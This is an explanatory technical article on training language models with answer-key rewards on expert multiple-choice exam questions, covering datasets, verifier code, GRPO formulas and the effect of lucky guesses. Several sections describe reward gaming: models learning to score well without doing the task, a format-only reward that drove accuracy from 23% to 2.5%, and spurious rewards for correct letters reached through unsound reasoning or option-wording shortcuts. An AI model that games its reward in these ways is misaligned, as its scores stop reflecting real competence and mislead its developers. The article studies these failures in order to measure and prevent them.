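# Training language models on expert multiple-choice questions: what answer-key rewards teach and where they mislead

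## Expert exam questions as training data

Examining boards have long used multiple-choice questions to test doctors, lawyers and scientists, and researchers have used the same questions to measure what language models know. More recently, developers have begun training models on them. Each question comes with a list of options and the correct answer, so a short program can mark a model's answer without a human or an AI judge. Because the program checks only which option the model chose, a model that picks the right letter for a bad reason earns the same reward as one that worked the problem out.

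### The parts of a question

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical exam questions. A typical question describes a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, who has had burning on urination for a day. She has no fever, and no tenderness over the kidneys on examination. Which treatment is best? The options are (A) ampicillin, (B) ceftriaxone, (C) ciprofloxacin, (D) doxycycline, (E) nitrofurantoin and (F) none of the above. The correct answer is E.

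The case and the question about it form the *stem*. The six possible answers are the *options*, the five wrong ones are *distractors*, and the record that E is correct is the *answer key*. Writing these distractors took medical knowledge. Doctors generally avoid ciprofloxacin and doxycycline in pregnancy, so both drugs catch an examinee who recognises a urinary infection but forgets that the patient is pregnant. Ceftriaxone would suit a kidney infection, which the lack of tenderness makes unlikely. Distractors like these are strong because they attract someone who reasons badly. An eye drop would be a weak distractor, since anyone could rule it out. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, see the expert's wrong options as a resource for training because each one reflects a confusion that a model may share.

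### Costly to write, cheap to mark

Most of the questions in use come from professional exam writers. Jin, Pan and colleagues built the MedQA set (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020) from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and from mock tests, all free to read online. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, the larger MedMCQA set has about 194,000 questions, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams from 1991 to 2022 and from practice tests by medical professionals. Far fewer questions are available for other professions. When Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues assembled the general test MMLU (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020), they found fewer than 5,000 questions available from the multistate bar exam for American lawyers.

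New expert-level questions are expensive to produce. *SuperGPQA* (2025), by the research group M-A-P and its partners, describes the costs of building a question set that covers 285 graduate subfields. The team first had student annotators look for source material, but experts judged the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, and the team lost a significant part of its early funding. Some annotators, including experts, then relied on exercise websites whose posted solutions were wrong, and the team paid again to correct the errors. In the final procedure, only experts chose the sources, students converted the problems into multiple-choice form, and seven language models answered them to expose suspicious items. Experts then re-solved those items with full access to the web, spending more than 30 minutes on each. A thousand such reviews would take more than 500 hours of specialist time,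 in addition to the time spent writing the questions.

Marking costs almost nothing by comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the format for MMLU partly because free text is hard to score. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical marking program, which searches the model's reply for the words "answer is" and a letter from A to J, tries a second pattern if the first fails, and picks an option at random if both do. The low cost matters even more in training than in testing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that one training run took 10,400 steps with 512 responses at each, or about 5.3 million responses in total, more than any panel of physicians could mark for medical questions.

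### The main question sets

Five sets recur in this research. MMLU also travels with a separate training split, which needs its own row because it has different authors.

| Set | Questions | Options per question | Who wrote them | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, English part | 12,723 | 4 in the common version, more in the original | Authors of US medical licensing exams and mock tests | Training (10,178 questions) and testing (1,273) |
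| MMLU | 15,908 | 4 | Authors of practice exams, course questions and textbook questions in 57 subjects; students collected them | Testing |
| MMLU training split | 99,842 | Mostly 4 | Mainly authors of reading-comprehension exams | Training |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | Up to 10, average 9.47 | Exam and textbook authors; GPT-4-Turbo added distractors and experts reviewed them | Testing, occasionally training |
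| GPQA | 448, of which 198 form the "Diamond" subset | 4 | Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry | Testing |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | Average 9.67 | Textbook and exam authors; students adapted the questions and experts reviewed them | Testing |

MedQA's English questions come in two versions that are easy to confuse, one with five answer options and one with four. Jin and colleagues made the four-option version by deleting one distractor at random from each question, to stay within fair use of copyrighted exams. Most later work uses that version, but Zhang and colleagues trained on the five-option original because it is harder.

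Most of MMLU's training split is not expert material. The dataset card, copied in GitCode's *cais mmlu*, lists several older collections as sources, including RACE. Hendrycks and colleagues class RACE as reading comprehension, where the answer lies in a passage supplied with the question. In the file list of a re-upload, Hugging Face's *mmmlu*, the RACE file takes up 154 megabytes and every other file less than 2. File size exaggerates RACE's share because its questions come with long passages, but *Zero-Shot Learners for Natural Language Understanding via a Unified Multiple Choice Perspective* (2022) puts RACE at 87,800 questions, which would be close to nine in ten of the split. A result from training on "MMLU" may therefore be weak evidence of medical or legal knowledge.

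GPQA, at the other extreme, is named for its graduate-level "Google-proof" questions. When tested on them, skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent an average of over 30 minutes per question and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The Diamond subset keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts missed. The full set has 448 questions, too few for large-scale training, and developers value it mainly as a test. MMLU-Pro was also built as a test, but Guo and colleagues used it to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. All of these sets contain some wrong or disputed answer keys, despite the expert review.

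### How a model learns from a question

A language model first learns by predicting what comes next in a large body of text. Developers then adjust it for particular purposes, and they can use exam questions in this second stage in two ways.

*Supervised finetuning* shows the model a prompt with a finished response and changes the model to make that response more probable. For the question about the pregnant patient, the finished response could be just the letter E, or a paragraph of explanation that ends in E. When Zhang and colleagues finetuned a comparison model on questions and answers alone, it could then only answer directly, without reasoning. To teach reasoning through supervised finetuning, a developer needs a person or another model to write the reasoning out.

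*Reinforcement learning* needs no finished response because the model writes its own complete attempts at the question, called *rollouts*. Each rollout receives a score, the *reward*, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring rollouts more likely. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each question and used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout's reward with those of the others for the same question.

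Most rollouts in this work contain a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. For the patient above, the model might infer a simple bladder infection from the lack of fever, then eliminate the drugs that should not be used in pregnancy. Wang and colleagues found that writing out such reasoning raised the score of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, by 19 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, but did not help on the older MMLU, where most questions call for recall.

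The reward can come from a learned model or from a program. In an earlier and still common approach, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences and supply the reward. DeepSeek avoided such learned scorers for reasoning tasks because it had seen models in long training runs learn to score well without doing the task. A *verifiable reward* comes from a program, called the *verifier*, that checks the final answer against something fixed. The verifier compares numbers for a mathematics problem, runs tests for a coding problem, and compares letters for an exam question. Training with these rewards is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. For exam questions, the reward is an *answer-key reward*, which depends on whether the final choice matches the key, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

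### From test to training material

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced MMLU, argues that it is implausible for a model to learn all of law from a small number of practice tests, since people learn a subject mainly by reading and listening. In its experiment, RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, scored 32.8% on the law test after finetuning on about 2,000 additional professional law questions, compared with 25% for guessing. The score rose to 36.1% when the model was first trained on 1.6 million legal case summaries. RoBERTa was tiny by later standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger models.

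Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR that November in *Tülu 3*, a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. It referred to a final training stage in which only verified answers earned reward. They applied it to mathematics and to instructions that a program could check had been followed. Exam questions were still used for testing rather than training. The team used MMLU to guide development and kept MMLU-Pro and GPQA as tests it did not look at until the end.

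DeepSeek made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards prominent in January 2025. Its model R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without any worked examples, and was rewarded only for its final answer and the format of its response. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Public discussion centred on the mathematics and code, but the current version of DeepSeek's paper also lists 22,000 multiple-choice science questions in the reinforcement learning data, though its main text hardly mentions them. Nearly half of these questions are about chemistry and almost a third are about biology. Each has four to eight options, and the reward depends on whether the model's choice matches the answer key.

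Other groups soon built experiments around expert exam questions. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that RLVR had mostly been used for mathematics and code because checkable answers were scarce elsewhere, and that multiple-choice questions provide such answers in many fields. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on MedQA. In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) widened the range to law, economics and the social sciences, using models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their pool of about 589,000 training items included the MMLU training split and about 193,000 multiple-choice questions that other language models had written.

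The evidence from law is thinner. *LegalΔ* (2025) applied RLVR to legal tasks, and *Unilaw-R1* (2025) tested a legal model on exam questions with one or several correct options. Simply matching the answer did not seem enough in either case. LegalΔ added a signal intended to improve the reasoning, and Unilaw-R1 used a model to check each response for logical consistency and legal validity. *LegalOne* (2026) starts with fully verifiable rewards and switches to scoring against a written rubric as the tasks grow longer and more complex.

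### What a correct choice leaves open

Training with an answer key rewards a model for picking the correct letter. A developer of a medical model wants it to know which antibiotic suits a pregnant patient and to be able to name the drug to a doctor who offers no list. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own work, calling multiple choice a synthetic setting that does not represent free-text answers, report writing or conversation. It is still unclear how far training a model to choose the right option also builds the knowledge and reasoning behind the choice, and developers have acted on different answers. Guo and colleagues note that the makers of the medical model AlphaMed trained on exam questions without changing them and reported gains, while the teams behind two large Chinese models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, discarded such questions or rewrote them without options.

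A better score on new questions from the same exam doesn't show whether a model has learned medicine or the question writers' habits, because the same people wrote those questions in the same style and with the same number of options. Gains on an exam written by other people are stronger evidence that it has learned medicine. The most direct test is to remove the options. A model that has learned the pharmacology should still answer nitrofurantoin when it sees only the stem, and its answer should change when the relevant facts do. If the pregnancy were in its final weeks, when doctors avoid nitrofurantoin because it can damage the newborn's red blood cells, the model should choose another drug.

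The reverse test hides the stem and shows only the options. *Options-only accuracy*, the rate at which a model still finds the keyed answer, should stay near chance. If it climbs during training, part of the gain comes from clues in the wording of the options. Someone also has to read the chains of thought to find *spurious rewards*, which are rewards for correct letters that follow unsound reasoning, because they can't be identified from the score alone.

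Even a gain that passes these tests may not come from the answer key. Reinforcement learning may only teach a model to follow the required layout or to write out reasoning it could already produce, so a fair baseline is the same model trained to do these things without the key's information. The size of the models tested also limits the conclusions. Most public experiments use models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, while the largest Tülu 3 model has 405 billion, and a large model that can solve the problem may rely less on a shortcut that a small model would use.

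## From an answer key to a change in the model

When a developer trains a model on the question about the pregnant patient, the answer key is used in only one step, when a program compares the model's letter with E. The other steps get a readable letter from the model and use the result of the comparison to make small changes to the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine what it writes. Some problems with this kind of training start in those other steps, even when the key is right.

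### The prompt and the rollouts

The prompt contains the stem, the lettered options and an instruction on how to format the response, but not the key. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) used a typical instruction to test models on ten-option questions: think step by step, then finish with "the answer is (X)", where X is a letter. *Med-U1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead asked the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, so a program can find the answer without interpreting the text around it.

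The model then responds to the same prompt several times. At each point it assigns a probability to every next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The rollouts therefore differ, and some may end in E and others in C. *Med-U1* sampled eight rollouts per question. Akter and colleagues did the same, and with 128 questions in each batch, they collected 1,024 responses at a time.

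Small models often do not follow the requested layout at first. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) began with supervised finetuning because the original model did not reliably write the tags that the scoring program needed to find the answer.

### Reading and scoring the answer

A strict verifier, for responses that must contain one pair of answer tags, could look like this:

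```
function reward(response, key, allowed_letters):
    answers = every passage between answer tags
    if count(answers) != 1:
        return 0        # tags missing or repeated
    letters = every capital letter standing alone in answers[0]
    if count(letters) != 1:
        return 0        # no letter, or more than one
    if letters[0] not in allowed_letters:
        return 0        # e.g. H when the options run from A to F
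    if letters[0] == key:
        return 1
    return 0
```

The requirement of exactly one letter matches the rule in *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning. The check against the allowed letters follows NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing verifiers, which warns that a loose search pattern can match ordinary words that aren't answers. On a ten-option question, for instance, a search for any lone capital from A to J would match the article "A" and the pronoun "I".

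A strict rule rejects some right answers, and a loose rule accepts some wrong ones. The table applies two rules to invented responses to the patient question, whose correct answer is E.

| End of the response | Program above | Last lone capital from A to F |
|---|---|---|
| "E" between the tags | E, reward 1 | E, reward 1 |
| "Nitrofurantoin" between the tags | No letter, reward 0 | Whichever letter the reasoning mentioned last |
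| "E, or A if she is allergic" between the tags | Two letters, reward 0 | A, reward 0 |
| "The best choice is E", without tags | No tags, reward 0 | E, reward 1 |
| "C" between the tags, then a note that E is an alternative | C, reward 0 | E, reward 1 |

A similar problem arises when a response gives more than one final answer. NVIDIA advises developers to use the last final-answer marker in a response, but the sample program in the same guide uses the first. If a response marks C as its final answer and then changes it to E, the correct option, it would receive no reward under that program.

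How often extraction fails depends on the model and the pattern. *Make a Choice! Knowledge Base Question Answering with In-Context Learning* (2023) found a valid letter in about 94% of chain-of-thought responses. One in six failures named more than one letter, and another one in six gave an option's text without its letter. In *ABCD* (2026), the first search pattern worked on more than 95% of outputs for most models but on only 70 to 80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting slips such as missing spaces. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) discarded 17% of responses on average, including those in which the program could not find a required statement of confidence. Some of the models explained the right answer without stating it.

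An unreadable answer only lowers the score in a test, but in training it also changes the model. A correct response without tags earns 0 while correct responses with tags earn 1, so the update makes the untagged response less likely. The model soon learns the layout, which is useful, but part of the early rise in reward may come from layout alone. Fallback rules also need more care in training. If MMLU-Pro's marking program were used to compute the reward, its random pick would reward, on average, one in ten unreadable responses to a ten-option question. Some evaluators use a second language model to read the answer, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) does with GPT-4o-mini, but this adds cost and introduces the second model's mistakes.

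Asking the model for only the option's letter works slightly better than asking for the letter and the option's text. Akter and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways, and it averaged 54.5% across seven benchmarks with the letter alone and 53.3% with the text included. They attribute the gap to exact text matching, which would reject "(A) the sky is generally blue most times" when the key has "(A) Sky is blue".

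### When the reward favours the format

Developers combine the format check with the answer key in different ways. Akter and colleagues give a reward only when both the format and the answer are right. *Med-U1* scores the two separately, each as +1 or −1. The machine-learning library PyTorch includes a reward for mathematics problems that gives 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in valid tags and 0 for anything else. Partial credit gives a model something to learn from when it rarely produces a readable answer, but the model can get that credit without solving the problem.

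One small experiment rewarded a model only for putting an answer in tags. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, on 100 school mathematics problems. Over the first 20 training steps, the share of correctly formatted responses rose from 44% to 97%, while accuracy fell from 23% to 6%. Correct formatting later reached 100%, and accuracy ended at 2.5%. By then nearly every response earned the same reward, so training did nothing to restore accuracy. In a separate run with a reward weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, both improved.

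Another run from the same experiment shows how better formatting can be mistaken for better mathematics. This time the reward required the right number inside the tags. Accuracy by that measure rose from 10% to 27%, but the share of well-formatted responses also more than doubled. When an AI judge graded the answers regardless of tags, the trained model got 24 of 50 test problems right and the untrained model got 23. The experimenter ran each setting only once, on a very small model and on problems without options, so the figures may not carry over to exam questions. They still show why a developer should measure accuracy with a different program from the one that assigns the reward.

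### Training directly on the letter

Supervised finetuning avoids the extraction problem during training because the developer supplies the response. In the set-up of *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the prompt contains the question, its options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, and the finished response is the correct letter. Only that letter counts towards the *loss*, the number that training reduces. The loss is the *cross-entropy*:

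$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $y^*$ is the keyed letter, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid q)$ is the probability the model gives the keyed letter after reading the prompt. If the model gives E a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.9, it is 0.11. Each update raises the probability of E, and because the probabilities add up to one, the total probability of the other tokens falls by the same amount.

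This method can teach the model to choose a letter it would never have chosen, but not the reasoning behind the answer. Because the same parameters also produce the model's reasoning at other times, training may also affect that reasoning in ways the loss doesn't measure. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) describes two alternatives for very small models. One trains the model to write the text of the right option and ignores the distractors. The other has the model score the text of every option and raises the right option's score relative to the distractors' scores.

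*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows mathematically that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both make some response more probable, but reinforcement learning weights each response by its reward. Reinforcement learning updates the model on the whole response, so if a rollout contains 300 tokens of reasoning followed by the answer E, the update affects the reasoning as well as the answer. The model may learn to reason at greater length, or to check for pregnancy before choosing a drug.

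Reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a response that never appears among the rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, reports a consistent result. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model did better on mathematics under a majority vote over many attempts, but it was no more likely to get at least one attempt right. The paper concludes that training mostly increased how often the model produced correct answers it could already reach. This limit is weaker for multiple-choice questions, because the model can pick the right letter by luck. It can then learn the letter for a question without acquiring the knowledge behind it.

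### Comparing the rollouts in a group

GRPO remains in use at the end of 2026. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), for example, models part of its training design on the use of GRPO in DeepSeek-V4. The algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better a rollout did than the others for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

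$A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. The mean and standard deviation (std) are over all the rewards in the group. In practice, programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts about the pregnant patient and five of them choose E. The rewards are five 1s and three 0s, with a mean of 5/8 = 0.625 and a standard deviation of √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, about +0.77, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.625)/0.484, about −1.29. Each wrong rollout gets a larger push because there are fewer of them and the advantages sum to zero. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026)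 gives a shortcut for rewards with two possible values. The advantage of a right answer is √(number wrong / number right), here √(3/5), and the advantage of a wrong answer is −√(number right / number wrong), here −√(5/3).

The calculation removes the original scale of the rewards. If a wrong answer earned −1 instead of 0, the advantages would be the same, so a penalty for wrong answers matters only if the model has a further choice, such as declining to answer. Removing the scale also means that a small bonus can produce large advantages. If a group under PyTorch's scheme has eight wrong responses, four with valid tags and four without, their rewards are 0.1 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as in a group with four right answers and four wrong ones. Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), doesn't divide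 by the standard deviation, so the same group would have advantages of only +0.05 and −0.05.

### Updating the model

The training program next changes the parameters to increase the following quantity, which *DeepSeekMath* calls the GRPO objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right]$$

$$J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

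$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts $q$ in the training set and the groups of rollouts sampled for them.
- $J_i$ is the contribution of one rollout, averaged over its tokens.
- $o_i$ is rollout number $i$ and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens. $o_{i,t}$ is its token number $t$, and $o_{i,<t}$ stands for all the tokens before that one.
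- $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that wrote the rollouts. Their ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ shows how much more or less likely a token has become since then.
- The clip function replaces a ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ and a ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ with $1+\varepsilon$. The developer chooses $\varepsilon$.
- $D_{i,t}$ estimates how far the model has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It equals $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. It is zero when the two agree.
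- $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Akter and colleagues used 0.001.

Clipping limits how much training can gain from one batch of rollouts. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote it. The objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.60 if the advantage is positive, or once it falls to 0.40 if the advantage is negative. Wang, Basu and colleagues point out that clipping does not shrink the advantage itself. Clipping also has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1, and *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch.

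Later versions weight tokens and compute the ratio differently. In the formula above, a token in a 100-token rollout has five times the weight of a token in a 500-token rollout with the same advantage. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most current training libraries remove that difference by averaging over all tokens in the group. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used GSPO for its science experiments. GSPO computes and clips one ratio for the whole response but still compares rewards within a group.

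### The same credit for every step

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage $A_i$. One of the five correct rollouts might recommend nitrofurantoin because it works well in infected kidneys. That is false, since the drug reaches useful concentrations in urine but not in kidney tissue. The false claim still gets +0.77, the same as a sound argument in another correct rollout. One of the three wrong rollouts might correctly rule out ciprofloxacin and doxycycline because of the pregnancy, but then choose ceftriaxone. Its correct steps still get −1.29.

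Over many questions, sound steps should appear more often in correct rollouts, so training should reinforce them on average. This effect is weaker when a model can reach the right letter without them. Sound steps can also go unrewarded, as in responses shown by Wang, Basu and colleagues where a trained model derives the right result and then picks the wrong letter. *DeepSeekMath* reports that scoring each reasoning step worked better than scoring only the outcome in a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. But those step scores came from a learned reward model, and an answer key contains no information about individual steps.

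The size of the advantage causes a further problem on questions with few options. If one rollout in 16 is correct, its advantage is √15, about 3.87, compared with 1 when half the group is correct. Giving a rare success this extra weight makes sense for a hard problem without options, because the success probably reflects good reasoning. With four options, however, 16 blind guesses produce four correct answers on average, so a single success doesn't indicate understanding. Wang, Basu and colleagues also give a formula for the share of correct answers that come from reasoning. If a model works out the answer in 20% of rollouts and guesses among four options in the rest, half of its correct rollouts are lucky guesses.

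They propose an alternative called SignBalance, which gives every correct rollout the same weight regardless of how many others succeeded. After training on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 35.4% with SignBalance on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, and 29.5% with GRPO. It lost three points on MATH-500, which has no options. This is weak evidence that the method would help with exam questions, because the training problems had no options either, and DAPO, an earlier variant of GRPO, reached 36.2% on AQuA without correcting for guessing. SignBalance also gives a lucky guess as much credit as a careful derivation in the same group.

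### Why blind guesses still change the model

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The key then does not affect the update, and only the penalty $\beta D_{i,t}$ can still move the parameters, pulling them back towards the reference model. DAPO leaves such groups out.

A question therefore contributes through its key only when the group is mixed. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of a mixed group as

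$$s(p; G) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single rollout is correct. The formula subtracts the chance that all $G$ rollouts are right and the chance that all are wrong. For a model guessing blindly among four options, $p$ is 0.25. With eight rollouts, the chance that all are right is 0.25⁸, or about 0.00002, and the chance that all are wrong is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The group is mixed about 90% of the time. The same formula gives the other rows below.

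| Question the model knows nothing about | Chance that one rollout is correct | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 90% |
| Six options | 17% | 77% |
| Ten options | 10% | 57% |
| No options, correct once in 1,000 attempts | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| No options, never correct | 0% | 0% |

Sampling more rollouts helps with hard open-ended questions, but on multiple-choice questions it makes a group of pure guesses even more likely to contain both right and wrong answers. With 16 rollouts and four options, 99% of such groups do.

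The 90% figure for mixed groups assumes that a guessing model is equally likely to pick each letter, and a model that favours one letter will produce fewer. If it always chose C when it did not know the answer, all its groups on those questions would be uniform. If it chose C in 90% of rollouts and split the rest evenly among the other letters, about 32% of its groups would be mixed, averaged over questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters.

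A model that guesses on a four-option question about a drug it has never encountered will usually still get an update. On average, two of its eight rollouts pick the right letter. When exactly two do, each has an advantage of +1.73, and the update reinforces whatever reasoning the model wrote before those guesses. GRPO can produce such updates even when the reward is meaningless. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a coin flip decided the reward for each response, and the advantages depended only on the flips. Blind guesses on an exam question differ because the reward always goes to the keyed letter. The updates therefore favour that letter consistently, even though the accompanying reasoning did not help the model find it.

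An open-ended version of the question would avoid this. A model that doesn't know the drug will almost never write its name, so all eight rollouts fail and the key produces no update. That wastes some computing time but doesn't reinforce any bad reasoning. When the question has options, the developer also can't easily filter out questions the model can only guess at, because two correct rollouts out of eight could come from a model that guessed every time or from one that can work out the answer a quarter of the time.

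## Guessing, elimination and the quality of wrong options

A model can pick the right letter by working out the answer, by ruling out the other options or by guessing. How much a correct letter proves depends partly on the number of options and how tempting the wrong ones are.

### What a correct letter proves

Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share $w$ of questions and gets all of those right, and on the rest it guesses blindly among $n$ options. The share of its correct answers that rest on sound reasoning is then

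$$\frac{w}{w+(1-w)/n}$$

If the model reasons soundly on 40% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, it gets another 0.6/4 = 15% right by luck. Sound reasoning then accounts for 40 of every 55 correct answers, or 73%. The table shows this share for easier and harder questions.

| Questions the model can work out | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
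| 40% | 57% | 73% | 87% |
| 80% | 89% | 94% | 98% |

A correct answer is the weakest evidence that the model worked out the problem when the questions are hard, which is where it has the most to learn. If a model can work out only a tenth of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest at random, more than two thirds of its correct answers will be lucky guesses.

Real models rarely guess blindly, which makes the problem worse. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, and the 73% falls to 57%. Suppose the distractors for the pregnant patient were insulin, an eye drop and a sleeping pill. A model that knows only that nitrofurantoin is an antibiotic would pick it every time without noticing the pregnancy. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model whose GRPO data consisted only of multiple-choice questions, reports that even complex medical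 cases often had simple, guessable answers in this format, so the reward was a poor measure of what the model understood.

Elimination can be sound reasoning. A doctor who rejects ciprofloxacin and doxycycline because the patient is pregnant is using the knowledge that the question tests, although this method works only when there is a list of options.

### Which reasoning the reward favours

Because GRPO compares rollouts within a group, lucky answers matter only in relation to sound ones. Let $w$ now be the share of rollouts for one question that reason soundly from the stem. Sound reasoning picks the keyed letter with probability $r$, and the alternative, whether a guess or a shortcut, picks it with probability $g$. The average reward is

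$$\mu = wr + (1-w)g$$

Subtracting this average and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, gives the expected advantage of each kind of rollout:

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-w)(r-g)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = \frac{g-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-w(r-g)}{\sigma}$$

The difference between the two is $(r-g)/\sigma$. On average, training therefore favours sound reasoning if $r > g$, the alternative if $g > r$, and neither if they are equal. The table shows the difference when 40% of rollouts use sound reasoning.

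| Alternative to sound reasoning | $r$ | $g$ | $r-g$ | Advantage of sound reasoning over the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess without options, never right | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.88 |
| Blind guess among ten options | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Blind guess among four options | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Blind guess between two options | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Elimination on a hard question | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.21 |

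Blind guessing weakens the push towards sound reasoning but does not reverse it as long as sound reasoning does better than chance. Elimination can reverse it. In the last row, the model gets a hard case right 60% of the time when it reasons from the symptoms and 70% of the time when it discards the options that look wrong. The rollouts that reason from the symptoms have an average advantage of −0.13, and those that eliminate options have +0.08, so training makes reasoning from the symptoms rarer even though the answer key is correct. The reward is working correctly here, because elimination is the more accurate way to choose a letter on that question.

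Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) published this derivation as a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, and concluded that GRPO encourages correct reasoning even though it checks only the answer. The theorem assumes that $r$ is larger than $g$. They call this assumption "logical coherence" and justify it by the logical habits a model picks up in pretraining. Their evidence comes from mathematics. An AI judge read the chains of thought of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which more often produced a correct answer with correct reasoning after reinforcement learning. The assumption is plausible for mathematics problems without options, because a bad argument rarely ends in the right number. On exam questions, it depends on the distractors, so it may hold for only some questions.

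Both probabilities can also change during training. A model can get better at reasoning about infections, which raises $r$, but practice can't raise the success rate of a blind guess among four options above a quarter. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model had to judge whether programs contained bugs, under one of two reward schemes with the same expected reward at the start. One gave credit for a counterexample only if a checker confirmed it, and the other worked like a lottery. Training under the two schemes could produce opposite results. The starting values of $r$ and $g$ therefore don't determine the outcome, although sound reasoning that starts out less successful than guessing may become too rare to recover.

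### Luck and learnable shortcuts

Research on faulty verifiers helps predict how lucky answers affect a whole training run. It applies even when the answer key has no errors because, as *Checking the Checkers* points out, a spurious reward counts as a verifier's false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed random verifier errors. In their model, the outcome depends on the sign of $J$, the rate at which the verifier accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If "good" means soundly reasoned, $J$ equals $r-g$. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory predicts that errors only slow learning while $J$ stays positive, and that the model eventually does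 as well as it would with clean rewards. In practice, the delay can be substantial. In *Checking the Checkers*, a run with $J$ at 0.3 and errors that were mostly false positives reached 14.6% accuracy, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

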